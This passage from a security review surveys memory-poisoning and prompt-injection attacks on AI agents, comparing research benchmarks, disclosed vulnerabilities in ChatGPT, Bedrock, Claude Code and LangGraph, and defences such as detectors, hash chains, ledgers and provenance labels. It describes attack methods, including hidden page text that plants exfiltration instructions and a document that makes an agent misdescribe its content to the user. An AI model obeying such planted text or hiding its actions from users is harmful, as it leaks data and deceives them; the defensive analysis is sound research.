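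MiniMax-M2.5 saved nearly every false memory in the foreground tests, but the full attack usually failed because the model tends to include its private reasoning in its answers, which let users see what it had done. A better-behaved model, which gives short answers without those details, would hide the attack more effectively.

The success rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They started with 200 false memories and planted each one directly in an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4. They kept the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour, used 52 to train the attack, and tested it on the other 56. So the test measures how well an email can plant memories already known to change the agent's behaviour. It also starts with the email already in the inbox, so it leaves out spam filters.

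The training made a large difference. Five standard kinds of handwritten prompt injection never achieved full success against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. This may help explain why Gadgil and colleagues had so little success making Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own instruction files, after which they planted the text themselves. Their failure shows that simple attacks often don't work, but it doesn't show that the agents would resist an attacker who trained a model for the purpose.

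An agent that notices one attack may also become more careful about others. When the first planted rule they encountered was to install a package with known flaws, Opus 4.7 followed it in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%. When an earlier session had exposed them to a rule to reveal a private login key, neither model ever installed the package. Gadgil and colleagues suspect that the more obvious attack made the models more cautious, but they ran only ten trials for each order and didn't test this explanation separately.

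### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table summarises the main tests. "Changed behaviour" includes answers as well as actions.

| Study | Attacker | Access assumed | Memory | Models | Writes that stuck | Later changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (MINJA) | Another user | Can question an agent with shared memory | Past questions and answers | 2025 or earlier | High under ideal conditions | High under ideal conditions; much lower with genuine memories |
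| Zou and colleagues (eTAMP) | Online seller | Can add text to a web page | Complete task records | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and four open models | Not measured | 0–32.5% of tests, depending on the model and method |
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (MPBench) | Author of outside content | Can supply text the agent reads | Notes, summaries and procedures | GPT-OSS-120B | 34% on OpenClaw, 67% on Hermes | 17% and 65% of successful writes |
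| Zhang and colleagues (MemGhost) | Stranger | Can send one email | Files; also Mem0 | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 | 73–96% in the background | 71–91% of attempts, with the user unaware |
| Gadgil and colleagues (Bad Memory) | Anyone who can change a project file | Direct write | Instruction and knowledge files | Two Claude and two GPT models | Planted text remained after three sessions in 0–100% of trials, depending on the model and goal | 0–100%, depending on the model and goal |
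| Gao and colleagues (MemPoison) | User, outside tool or another agent | Can supply text but not edit the store | Passages, facts or summaries | Ten, including GPT-5 | Cases chosen as suitable for saving | 55–67% of cases |
| Yang and colleagues (MemoryDojo) | Author of outside content | Can add text to one tool result | Five systems | GPT-5.6 Luna in the main test | 77–100% | 9–46% of later tasks |

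The last column mixes several kinds of percentage. The MPBench figure leaves out attacks that failed to get into memory, whereas MemGhost's includes them. MemoryDojo counts each later task, so its figure for A-MEM could be given as 44% of tasks or 71% of runs. Both are correct, but neither measures the same thing as a MemGhost result.

The results for OpenClaw depend heavily on the method. In MPBench, 17% of saved instructions later affected the agent. In MemGhost's background tests with GPT-5.4, 96.4% of the emails planted a memory and 87.5% changed the agent's later behaviour, so about nine in ten saved memories had an effect. The two tests used different models, and Zhang and colleagues had removed the memories that didn't work on this agent, which MPBench did not do.

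The attackers also put in very different amounts of effort. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write their emails, and Yang and colleagues refined the text for each memory system. If a study using simple text reports a lower rate, its agent may be safer or its attack may be weaker. To find out, researchers would have to run the same attack on the agents being compared.

Comparisons within a study are more useful than comparisons between studies. MemoryDojo used the same tasks and model with all five memory systems, so it gives good evidence that the choice of system matters, although the systems retrieved different amounts of text and each had its own version of the attack. The comparison between Hermes and OpenClaw suggests that broad rules for automatic saving increase the risk, but the two agents also differ in how they load what they save.

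The results for Mem0 differed between two settings, so they are hard to generalise. In MemoryDojo, where Mem0 extracted facts from a record of each session, it saved the attacker's text less often than the other systems did. But MemGhost achieved full success in 85.7% of background tests when Mem0 replaced the usual files in OpenClaw and Hermes. In those tests the agent sent the memory to Mem0 itself, so the attacker had to persuade the agent that the text was worth saving. Extracting facts may give little protection once the agent has presented the attacker's claim as a fact.

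### How prompt-injection defences performed

Many developers already use software that scans outside text for prompt injection. The MPBench researchers tested four such tools on attacks against memory:

| Tool | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% |

PromptArmor, which checks the text with a large language model, did best, catching 84% of the attacks that contained an instruction or another obvious sign but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Patlan and colleagues suspected the same weakness in the detectors they tested with CrAIBench. Training PIGuard on memory attacks raised its overall detection rate to 47.7%, while adapting PromptArmor lowered its rate slightly.

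Defences at other stages also often failed against MemGhost. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 92% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still saved the false memory in 49% of tests. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of what an agent did, missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw but only 40% on an agent built with Claude Code's software kit. Most of these percentages match fractions of about 108 cases, not 56, so the tests probably included cases that the researchers had used to train the attack. That would make the defences look weaker than they are against new cases.

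Gao and colleagues compared twelve defences on three kinds of attack. In the simplest, a single record contains the whole harmful claim. In the second, several harmless-looking records become harmful when the agent retrieves them together. For example, one record might say that a company has a new server, another might say that the server is faster, and a third might give an address that belongs to the attacker. In the third, a record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly financial report. The table shows how often the attacker's text changed the agent's answer under some of these defences.

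| Defence | All attacks | Single record | Combined records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Give more weight to reliable sources when retrieving | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Input moderation | 30.8% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| PromptGuard, a prompt-injection detector | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
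| Consistency check before saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model approves each write | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Several defences combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

These results are better than those for MemGhost. The combined defence prevented most of the attacks, and the agents still answered 93.8% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 94.4% without it. But Gao and colleagues had fixed their cases in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to the defences. Input moderation and memory sanitisation come from Sunil and colleagues, who cite earlier reports that existing defences did little against MINJA.

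Most of the defences were weaker against combined and dormant records than against single ones. A filter that checks each note as it arrives can't easily reject "the new server is faster", because the note is harmless by itself and may be true. Giving more weight to reliable sources did almost nothing against single records but worked unusually well against combined ones, probably because a combined attack fails if any necessary note is missing.

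One of the simplest defenses was to have the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken. When Zhang and colleagues added this request to the foreground tests of MemGhost, the attack's full success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, because the agent nearly always revealed what had happened. With Sonnet 4.6 it fell only from 48.2% to 23.2%. The OpenClaw agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of the tests, so the user would have had to read the report and delete the note. The request also doesn't help when an agent checks the inbox while its user is away.

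## Case reports and field observation of deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far ran on test agents, with inboxes and web pages that the researchers had prepared. Security researchers have also found ways to write to the state of products that the public uses, and have reported them to the vendors. Nearly all of these cases are demonstrations, so they show that a route existed on a certain date, but usually give little evidence of how often anyone used it. They also show how vendors respond.

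### Web pages, files and emails

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration with a more serious effect, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When a user asked ChatGPT about a malicious page, it saved an instruction from the page to its memory. In every later chat, it sent the conversation to Rehberger's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text.

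OpenAI had known since April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through images. In December 2023 it added a check to the web version, but the later macOS app shipped without it. Before ChatGPT had a memory, such a leak normally ended with the chat. OpenAI fixed the leak in the macOS app in September 2024, but as Rehberger warned, a website could still make ChatGPT save any content to its memory.

OpenAI has since restricted what outside text can do, and researchers have found ways around the restrictions. For example, OpenAI had a separate model, SearchGPT, read web pages without access to the user's memories. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an attacker could get SearchGPT to output instructions that ChatGPT then followed. A comment under a news article was enough to plant a memory. Tenable reported this in December 2024. Its advisory lists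 the flaw as unpatched, but the last entry in the advisory's timeline is from March 2025, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT is still vulnerable.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two more restrictions, in place by September 2025. A chat that used a connector, such as the link to Gmail, couldn't then use memory. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But a chat could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards, and a shared file could still create memories. Radware's file planted a rule in memory that made ChatGPT read a particular email from the attacker before answering anything. The memory didn't need to contain a web address, because the email could supply the rest of the attack.

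Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, nearly three months after the report. Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed. It gives a 100% success rate for one version of the attack but not the number of trials.

OpenAI can't simply stop ChatGPT from saving what it reads in a file to memory, because users sometimes want it to do that. OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around background processing since these reports, and none of them tests the new system.

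**Amazon Bedrock.** In October 2025, two researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a travel assistant they had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* explains that a model summarises the conversation at the end of each session. Bedrock then adds the summary to the system instructions in that user's later sessions, for up to 365 days if the developer chooses.

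The researchers' web page listed national parks and their nearest airports. Hidden text below the list imitated the markers that Bedrock puts around a conversation, so part of the page looked like instructions to the model writing the summary. The user got a normal answer about the parks, but the summary recorded the hidden instruction as one of the session's goals. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the booking details to the researchers' server.

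Bedrock's standard prompt for summaries tells the model to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation", which probably helped the attack.

Unit 42's researchers had left Bedrock's optional guardrails off. Amazon told them that the guardrail against prompt attacks provides effective protection, and they agreed that the platform itself had no vulnerability. But their article doesn't report a test with the guardrail on, and similar detectors missed many attacks on memory in the MPBench tests. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which also sells a product for filtering prompt attacks.

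**Agentic browsers.** In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, about browsers with a built-in AI agent. In one test, a document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The document also contained an instruction to describe it as a text about butterflies if the user asked for a summary, so that the user wouldn't learn what had entered the conversation.

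That false claim lasted only as long as the chat, but other changes could last longer. A malicious page made the agent log the user into the attacker's account, an attack similar to the planted Gmail cookies in the study by Zheng and colleagues. In some browsers, an agent could also add pages to the user's browsing history. Some agents can read that history, so a false entry could later become part of their state. Trail of Bits doesn't report a write to a long-term memory store.

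The vendors declined to coordinate with Trail of Bits on disclosure, and the report doesn't name their products. Readers therefore can't check whether a particular browser was affected or has been fixed.

### Writes made with the victim's login

A website can sometimes write directly to an agent's state by using its visitor's login. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page causes the visitor's browser to send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the visitor's login cookie. In October 2025 the browser security company LayerX reported that a page could use this method to add instructions to ChatGPT's memory. The instructions would then be present on every device where the user logged in to the same account.

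LayerX withheld the technical details to avoid helping attackers, and its report gives no date for a fix, so outsiders can't easily confirm the finding. LayerX describes the result as remote code execution, but in its example, the attack led ChatGPT to write a script that would fetch code from a hostile server, and the user would still have to run it. ChatGPT included a warning, though a user could easily miss it.

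In *AIKatz*, Kupchik (2025) attacked the desktop apps for ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot from a program already running on the user's computer. All three apps use Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on. Chromium runs as several processes. It stops other programs from reading the storage process's memory but protects the network process much less. Kupchik's program could find the user's login token in the apps' memory and use it to send requests to the vendor as that user.

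He showed that he could write as well as read. In one demonstration, Copilot gave the opposite of whatever answer the user wanted. Copilot often ended conversations that didn't look like business, so he had to word the injected text to look like business.

In ChatGPT and Claude, a new message can replace an earlier one. Kupchik replaced the user's latest message with a request to save a memory, then restored the original. The conversation looked the same as before except for a small control for switching between versions of the message, but the false memory remained in the account.

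Storing these conversations with the vendor didn't protect them from a program on the user's laptop, because the vendor's server accepted the stolen login. Preamble's *ToolJack* likewise found that any program running as the user could obtain session tokens on two platforms, without special privileges or a visible prompt.

### Claude Code's memory files

Cisco reported in 2026 that a software package could take over Claude Code's memory. A user asks Claude Code to set up a project, and the agent offers to install the packages it needs. If the user agrees, a malicious package can run a script with the user's permissions during installation. Cisco's script did the following:

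- It overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine.
- It changed Claude Code's global settings to add a command that runs before each prompt and puts its output into the model's context.
- It changed the terminal's settings so that automatic memory would come back on at each launch, even if the user had disabled it.

The researchers first planted a harmless rule in memory about how to begin each answer, and Claude followed it every time. They took this as confirmation that memory had the authority of a system instruction, but the evidence is weak because a model would probably follow such a rule in an ordinary message too. Their second test is more worrying. They planted bad security practices and asked where to keep an API key, and the agent gave no warning when it recommended a source file that the user would then share with the rest of the project.

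The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested put the first 200 lines of memory in the system prompt, but Anthropic removed them in version 2.1.50. This reduces the weight of a false note, though Claude Code still loads its memory index at the start of each session. The command that the script added to the settings reaches the model separately, and Cisco doesn't mention any change to it.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler discusses the same method under the name MemoryTrap. According to the interview's introduction, one poisoned memory can spread between users. Cisco's own report demonstrates that the memory persists across one user's projects, sessions and restarts, but mentions effects on teammates only as a possible consequence.

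### Is local tampering a vulnerability?

Vendors have mostly answered reports about local programs by saying that the attacker already had too much access for the finding to count:

| Report | Vendor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kupchik | Microsoft | The attack stays within one user's login session, so it crosses no security boundary. Microsoft would reconsider if he showed otherwise. |
| Kupchik | Anthropic | The service that screens its vulnerability reports closed this one because the attack was local. |
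| Kupchik | OpenAI | After some initial interest, OpenAI said the problem seemed to lie in Windows and referred him to Microsoft. |
| Preamble | Anthropic | The attack is outside the company's threat model. |
| Cisco | Anthropic | The user of the machine is fully trusted, and so are scripts that run as the user. Users must vet the packages they install. Anthropic still changed the product. |

The vendors make the same argument that OpenClaw's developers make about memory files, and it's reasonable in both cases because malware that runs as the user has many other ways to do harm. OpenAI also reasonably argued that a weakness shared by most Chromium apps is hard for any one vendor to fix.

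But some of the damage can outlast the malware. Suppose a program on Ana's laptop steals her login and plants a false memory in her assistant. She discovers the program, erases the laptop and reinstalls everything. The memory is still on the vendor's server, and it affects the assistant on her phone. An antivirus scan won't find it, because it's a sentence in her account.

Vendors can also make these attacks harder with fairly little work. Kupchik published a short program that restricts access to an app's processes, and with it in place he could no longer read ChatGPT's memory. This removes an easy way to get Ana's stored conversations, though malware could still attack her by other means.

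The boundary between users also isn't always as firm as the vendors assume. Kupchik noticed that Claude's Windows app repeatedly tried to load a missing file because of a flaw in Intel's graphics driver. If Windows searches for such files in a folder that two people share, one of them could put a malicious file there for the other's app to load. Intel had received a report of the flaw in December 2023 but still gave no date for a fix.

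The vendors have a good case that they can't reliably keep out a program with all of the user's permissions, but their case for doing nothing to help users recover is weaker. A consumer assistant could record which device created each memory and let the user undo every change made from a stolen login. Anthropic already offers developers something similar through version records for its managed memory stores.

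### Flaws in the developers' software

Anthropic leaves it to developers to keep its memory tool inside the right folder, but the company's own TypeScript software kit did not do this reliably. OSV's *GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the kit checked only whether a requested path began with the memory folder's path. If an application kept notes for two customers in neighbouring folders called `ana` and `anabel`, a request from Ana's agent for Anabel's notes would pass the check, because the path to Anabel's folder begins with the whole path to Ana's.

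A prompt injection could therefore lead the model to read or write outside its memory folder. The flaw affected versions from 0.79.0 until the fix in 0.81.0. The advisory rates it as medium severity and doesn't report any attacks.

Other flaws involve deserialization, the rebuilding of objects from saved data, which has let attackers run programs through web session data. In December 2025, the security company Cyata (2025) disclosed one such flaw in LangChain, the framework that LangGraph extends. LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved key when it saves them. It didn't check whether ordinary data already contained that key, so it could later rebuild that data as if it were one of its own objects.

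An attacker could exploit this flaw through prompt injection, using text that led the model to put the reserved key in an extra field of its answer. When the application later reloaded the saved answer, LangChain built an object whose type the attacker had chosen from an approved list. One of those types could send a password or other secret from the server to an address the attacker controlled. This induced write needed no access to the database, and the attack worked without the model having to follow the saved text later.

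Cyata didn't find a way to run arbitrary code directly, but the flaw still received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. LangChain's developers fixed it within three weeks and paid a $4,000 bounty, reportedly the project's largest.

**LangGraph.** In *From SQLi to RCE*, Porat (2026) combined two flaws in LangGraph's checkpointers. First, the search function for old checkpoints copied the names of the search fields straight into the database query. If an application let users choose those fields, a user could add commands to the query. Second, the code that unpacked checkpoints could run any function that the checkpoint named.

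Porat used the first flaw to add a fake checkpoint to the search results. The stored data never changed, but LangGraph unpacked the fake checkpoint as if it had come from the database and ran the attacker's command on the server. The attack worked only on self-hosted systems that used SQLite and let users choose the search fields. A similar search flaw affected Redis, another database. LangChain's hosted service used PostgreSQL and wasn't vulnerable.

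According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), LangGraph's maintainers said in March 2026 that an attacker would need write access to the checkpoint store to exploit the unpacking flaw, and that such access would usually mean a serious incident had already happened. They knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing systems. Their assessment may have been accurate for developers who had installed the December fix for the SQLite search. On older versions, an ordinary user might have been able to exploit the flaw using only a search box.

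LangGraph has had several such problems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes an earlier unpacking flaw, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) describes a later one.

| Published | Flaw | What the attacker needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | LangGraph could run code when unpacking checkpoints in JSON, a text format | A crafted checkpoint saved in that format | Checkpoint library 3.0 |
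| December 2025 | LangGraph's SQLite search accepted added commands | An application that let users choose the search fields | SQLite package 3.0.1 |
| December 2025 | LangChain mistook saved data for its own objects | Influence over a saved part of the model's answer | LangChain core 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 |
| February 2026 | LangGraph's Redis search accepted added commands | An application that let users choose the search fields | Redis package 1.0.2 |
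| March 2026 | LangGraph could run code when unpacking checkpoints in a binary format | Write access to the store, or a fake search result | LangGraph 1.0.10 |
| July 2026 | LangGraph could rebuild unexpected objects from JSON checkpoints | Write access to the store | Checkpoint library 4.1.1 |

The July advisory tells developers to restrict write access to checkpoint stores and to treat their integrity as important. This is sensible, but Porat's attack shows that protecting the stored data isn't enough if the software can receive a forged copy when it retrieves that data.

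### Databases open to strangers

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

Wiz said that the exposure gave full control over the database, but its researchers only looked at the data, so the case demonstrates only read access. It also isn't clear that changes to the entries would have reached a model, because a conversation log may be separate from the copy that the service sends to the model.

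In early 2026, strangers could read private messages and about 1.5 million agent login keys in the database of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Moltbook's first fixes blocked access to the sensitive data but still let strangers change public posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing existing ones. Moltbook blocked these edits within hours of the first report.

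An attacker who edits a Moltbook post writes directly to Moltbook's database, but the post is still outside content to an agent that reads it. The attacker would also need the agent to follow or save the text. Unlike someone publishing an ordinary malicious post, the attacker could put words under the name of an agent that others already trusted, and could reach every reader of a popular post at once.

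### Links that plant recommendations

In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of real-world attempts to influence assistants' memories. The attempts used links, often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", that open the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page, and also to remember the company that placed the link as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

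The assistant receives this as a message from the user, so a defence that treats web pages as untrusted may not apply. A provenance label on the resulting memory might list the user as the memory's source, since the user clicked the button.

Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts meant to add content to an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts asked the assistant to remember a whole advertisement. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including one called CiteMET, whose sellers promise to help a website build a presence in AI memory.

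These companies wanted publicity, whereas most of the demonstrations above involved stolen data or malicious code. Publicity may be easier to achieve, as it was in the plan-injection tests by Patlan and colleagues. A biased recommendation is also hard for the user to recognise, because the assistant might have recommended the same company anyway.

The study counts attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether any recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a planted memory is hypothetical. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported in Copilot.

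The count also covers only links sent by email. It would leave out a button that thousands of people clicked on a website if nobody emailed the link, and any instructions hidden in the text of a page. Microsoft gives its customers a search for these links that looks for words such as "remember" and "trusted". If the researchers used a similar search, they would have missed prompts that made the same request in other words.

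Microsoft suggests that the practice is already widespread. The variety of industries supports the view that many companies adopted it independently, or at least bought the same tools. But the study doesn't include the total number of links examined, so 50 prompts could be a large or tiny share.

### Why so few victims are known

None of these reports identifies a customer whose agent did something harmful because of state that an attacker had planted. Such attacks may be rare, or people may not notice them. Lumia Security, Kupchik's employer, says in a report on Google's coding tool Antigravity that there is no sure way to detect the attacks it found, because they happen on the user's machine or need only a simple web request. The company sells monitoring software, but its explanation is plausible because a false memory, once written, looks like any other, and the agent's later actions come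 from the user's own account.

For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that the LangGraph advisories report no known exploitation of the flaws. Developers run LangGraph on their own servers, and its maintainers can't normally inspect the databases there.

The published cases aren't a representative sample either. Researchers rarely write about failed attempts to change an assistant's memory. Many of the companies that publish successful attacks also sell protection against them, and they have good reason to choose famous products. ChatGPT appears in five of the reports above, which may only reflect its popularity. A product with no published cases isn't necessarily safer.

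The surveys of relays by Liu and colleagues and of website plugins by Kaya and colleagues do report how many services they examined, so they can give the proportion that were dishonest or exposed. They don't measure how many people were harmed.

Vendors are in the best position to find a base rate for memories that originate in outside content. OpenAI or Anthropic could take a random sample of memories saved in sessions where the agent read outside content and check how many came from instructions in that content. Outside researchers can't do this because they have no access to customers' memories. The companies would have to protect users' privacy.

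## Formal guarantees and trials of defences

Many proposed defences for agent memory begin with a signature or a message authentication code. Either one shows that someone with the key stored a piece of text and that nobody has changed it since. The text may still be false, or something the agent should not have saved, because the agent's own software signs false notes the same way it signs any other.

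The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) overlooks this problem when it proposes signatures to "eliminate" the poisoning of memory databases. In its design, an authority signs a hash of each record's content, together with the numbers used to search for it, a timestamp and the author's identity. The agent's software discards any record that is unsigned or altered. This stops an intruder from adding a record to the database, but the agent can still add a false one.

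*SMSR* (2026) uses the signature only as a first step. A server computes an HMAC over each note, its session and its time, and admits only notes with valid tags. The system then answers the question several times, each time from a random sample of the admitted notes, and returns an answer that matches the most common verdict. This should reduce the influence of one false note among many good ones, but not of a false note that is the only one on its subject.

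Signing memory also leaves other routes open. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) notes that false text can still arrive as a tool's output. The paper also states that its zero success rate for forged memories follows from the design, because the software drops them before the model sees them, so the rate doesn't measure how a model behaves.

Suppose a stranger posts a comment on a hotel's page saying that deposits now go to a new bank account. Ana's travel agent reads the page while comparing hotels and saves the account number in a note. A week later, Ana asks the agent to pay her deposit. If the only defence is a MAC on each note, the tag is valid because the agent wrote the note itself, and the agent may send the money to the stranger.

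### A hash chain for the conversation

*Protecting Context and Prompts*, from February 2026, protects an agent's history with a hash chain. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the previous one. After each step, the software computes:

`H_(n+1) = SHA256(H_n ‖ σ ‖ result)`

Here *H_n* is the previous fingerprint, σ is the signature on the request that led to this step, and ‖ joins the pieces together. The table uses invented two-character fingerprints to show what happens when someone changes the second of three entries.

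| Entry | Original text | Fingerprint | Text after the edit | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search result: Flight B, €210 | 3f | Same | 3f |
| 2 | Plan: wait for a yes | 9a | Plan: reserve it with the saved card | c4 |
| 3 | Tool result: the hotel's page | 71 | Same | 0e |

The third fingerprint changes even though its text doesn't, because it also covers the second fingerprint. SHA-256 uses no secret key, so an intruder who could rewrite the whole record could also compute new fingerprints for it. The signatures on requests and tool results make such a rewrite harder, and a copy of the latest fingerprint stored elsewhere would reveal the rewrite.

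Each chain belongs to one user or agent, so Ben can't add to Ana's. A tool can also require an attestation, a signed record that an earlier step took place. For example, the travel company could refuse any payment without an attestation of Ana's approval.

The paper's theorems show that permissions can only shrink as the agent derives instructions from Ana's request. Each derived instruction carries a list of what it may and may not use. It may use something only if both its own policy and its parent's allow it, and it inherits every ban, so no combination of tools can reach something the original request ruled out. A separate limit on the number of derivations stops the agent from drifting away from the request through many small steps. These results don't depend on how the model behaves, but they assume that the signing keys are safe and that someone has written a suitable policy.

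If Ana's first request allowed only reading, the comment on the hotel page couldn't trigger a payment that day. But the page is a genuine tool result, so the chain records it as valid. When Ana asks for a payment a week later, her new request permits one, and the false account number passes every check unless the policy lists acceptable bank accounts. The paper acknowledges that its system doesn't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and it calls policy writing its biggest limitation.

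The paper reports 100% detection across six kinds of attack, no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. It doesn't give the number of trials or the attacks' success rates without the defence, and it leaves the details to appendices to be released if the paper is accepted. It describes the defence against gradual drift as cryptographic in one place and advisory in another. "Advisory" is more accurate, because that defence relies on a score from a language model. One of the two authors works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends. The trials are weak evidence, though the theorems hold without them.

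### A ledger that the attacker can't roll back

An attacker who restores an old copy of an agent's files also restores the old version of any fingerprint stored with them. *ElephantAgent*, from July 2026, therefore keeps its record of the latest state on separate machines with trusted hardware. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) that such hardware isolates a program from the computer's operating system and the cloud operator's software. It also lets another computer verify which program is running inside, a process called remote attestation.

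The protected state includes tool descriptions, standing instructions, the transcript and selected notes. Each query follows these steps:

1. A checker hashes the current state and compares the result with the latest entry in the ledger. If they differ, the query stops.
2. The agent makes a plan and calls its tools.
3. The checker works out what the new state will be and sends its hash to the ledger.
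4. The ledger returns a signed receipt, and the software then saves the new state.

The proof compares this system with an ideal one on a machine that nobody can tamper with. It shows that, for every query, the real agent either receives the state that the ideal agent would have had, or stops. The proof assumes that the ledger works as specified, that nobody can bypass the checker, that the cryptography is sound, and that the attacker can't control the model or the agent's connection to it.

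The researchers added the system to DeepSeek Harness, a coding agent, and tested it and five other defences against two attacks. In the rollback, the attacker restored an old version of a project's instructions, which approved an outside company to review code. The current version banned that company from confidential work. In the "rug pull", a tool provider got approval for a harmless tool description and then changed it to make the agent hand over private notes. The table shows how many of ten trials leaked the secret.

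| System | Rug pull | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 5 | 10 |
| MemLineage (signed notes with recorded sources) | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard (consistency checks on memories) | 10 | 7 |
| Tool pinning (hashes of approved tool descriptions) | 0 | 10 |
| ACE (checks on the flow of information) | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing (a model filters tool results) | 8 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | 0 | 0 |

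Signing and pinning failed against the rollback because the attacker restored the old signatures and pins along with the old instructions. The MemLineage result comes from a third party's version of the software, because MemLineage's developers hadn't released their own. ElephantAgent also withstood 140 attacks on its own mechanism, including fake ledgers and crashes during an update.

The protected agent completed all 50 trials of ordinary coding tasks, as the original did. It took 2% to 7% longer, or about 0.6 to 1 second per trial, after adjustment for variation in the model's speed.

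ElephantAgent would not stop Ana's agent from using the false account number. The agent saved the note through its normal workflow, so the ledger treats it as part of the latest genuine state. The researchers tested a similar case, in which an online notice contained an instruction for the agent to reveal its current work, and the ledger accepted the notice in all ten trials. They then gave the recorded history to GPT-6 Astra. It identified the step where the notice had entered in every trial, and it raised no alarms in ten clean sessions. The system then restored the state from before that step. The travel company could use the same procedure to remove the false note, but this wouldn't recover Ana's money.

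Recovery also discards genuine changes made after the restored checkpoint. If Ana had withdrawn a permission since then, recovery would restore it, and she would have to withdraw it again. *Always-On Agents* warns of this and notes that only 27 of the 435 works it surveys include any way to roll back. *Safe to Resume?* describes how an attacker can exploit ordinary recovery without altering a checkpoint, by influencing what the agent does just before the software saves or restores one.

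A crash just after a payment can still cause a duplicate, so the payment service has to recognise the repeat. The ledger also doesn't cover ordinary working files. When the researchers changed a saved document outside the protected state, every check passed and the agent read the false text.

### Notes that record their sources

MemLineage is vulnerable to rollback, but it addresses the problem that ElephantAgent leaves until after the event, a false note that the agent wrote itself. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, sign every note and record which earlier items the model had in front of it when it wrote the note. Each source has a trust label, from 0 for the user's own requests to 3 for outside text such as web pages. It also has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced the note. The new note takes the worst label among the sources whose weight is above a threshold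 τ:

`trust(c) = max over sources p of [w(p,c) > τ] × trust(p)`

The bracket equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ana's request has a weight of 0.9 in the deposit note, the hotel page has 0.8, and the threshold is 0.3. The note's label is the larger of 1 × 0 and 1 × 3, which is 3. When the agent later tries to pay, a gate blocks the payment because the account number came from outside text. The agent can still use the note to answer a question about the hotel.

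Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted label survives any number of rewritings, provided that every link is above the threshold. But suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the link weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each rewriting. The fifth weight is then about 0.22, so the system finds no strong source and labels the note as trusted.

A simple rule can give every retrieved item a weight of 1, which catches more sources but marks more harmless notes as untrusted. Alternatively, a second model can estimate each item's influence, though an attacker might mislead it. The guarantee also requires that nobody steals the signing keys or tampers with the host software.

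The main trial used scripted agents and three attacks:

| Defence | Note from an unknown writer | Poisoned note signed by the agent | Outside claim that the agent rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

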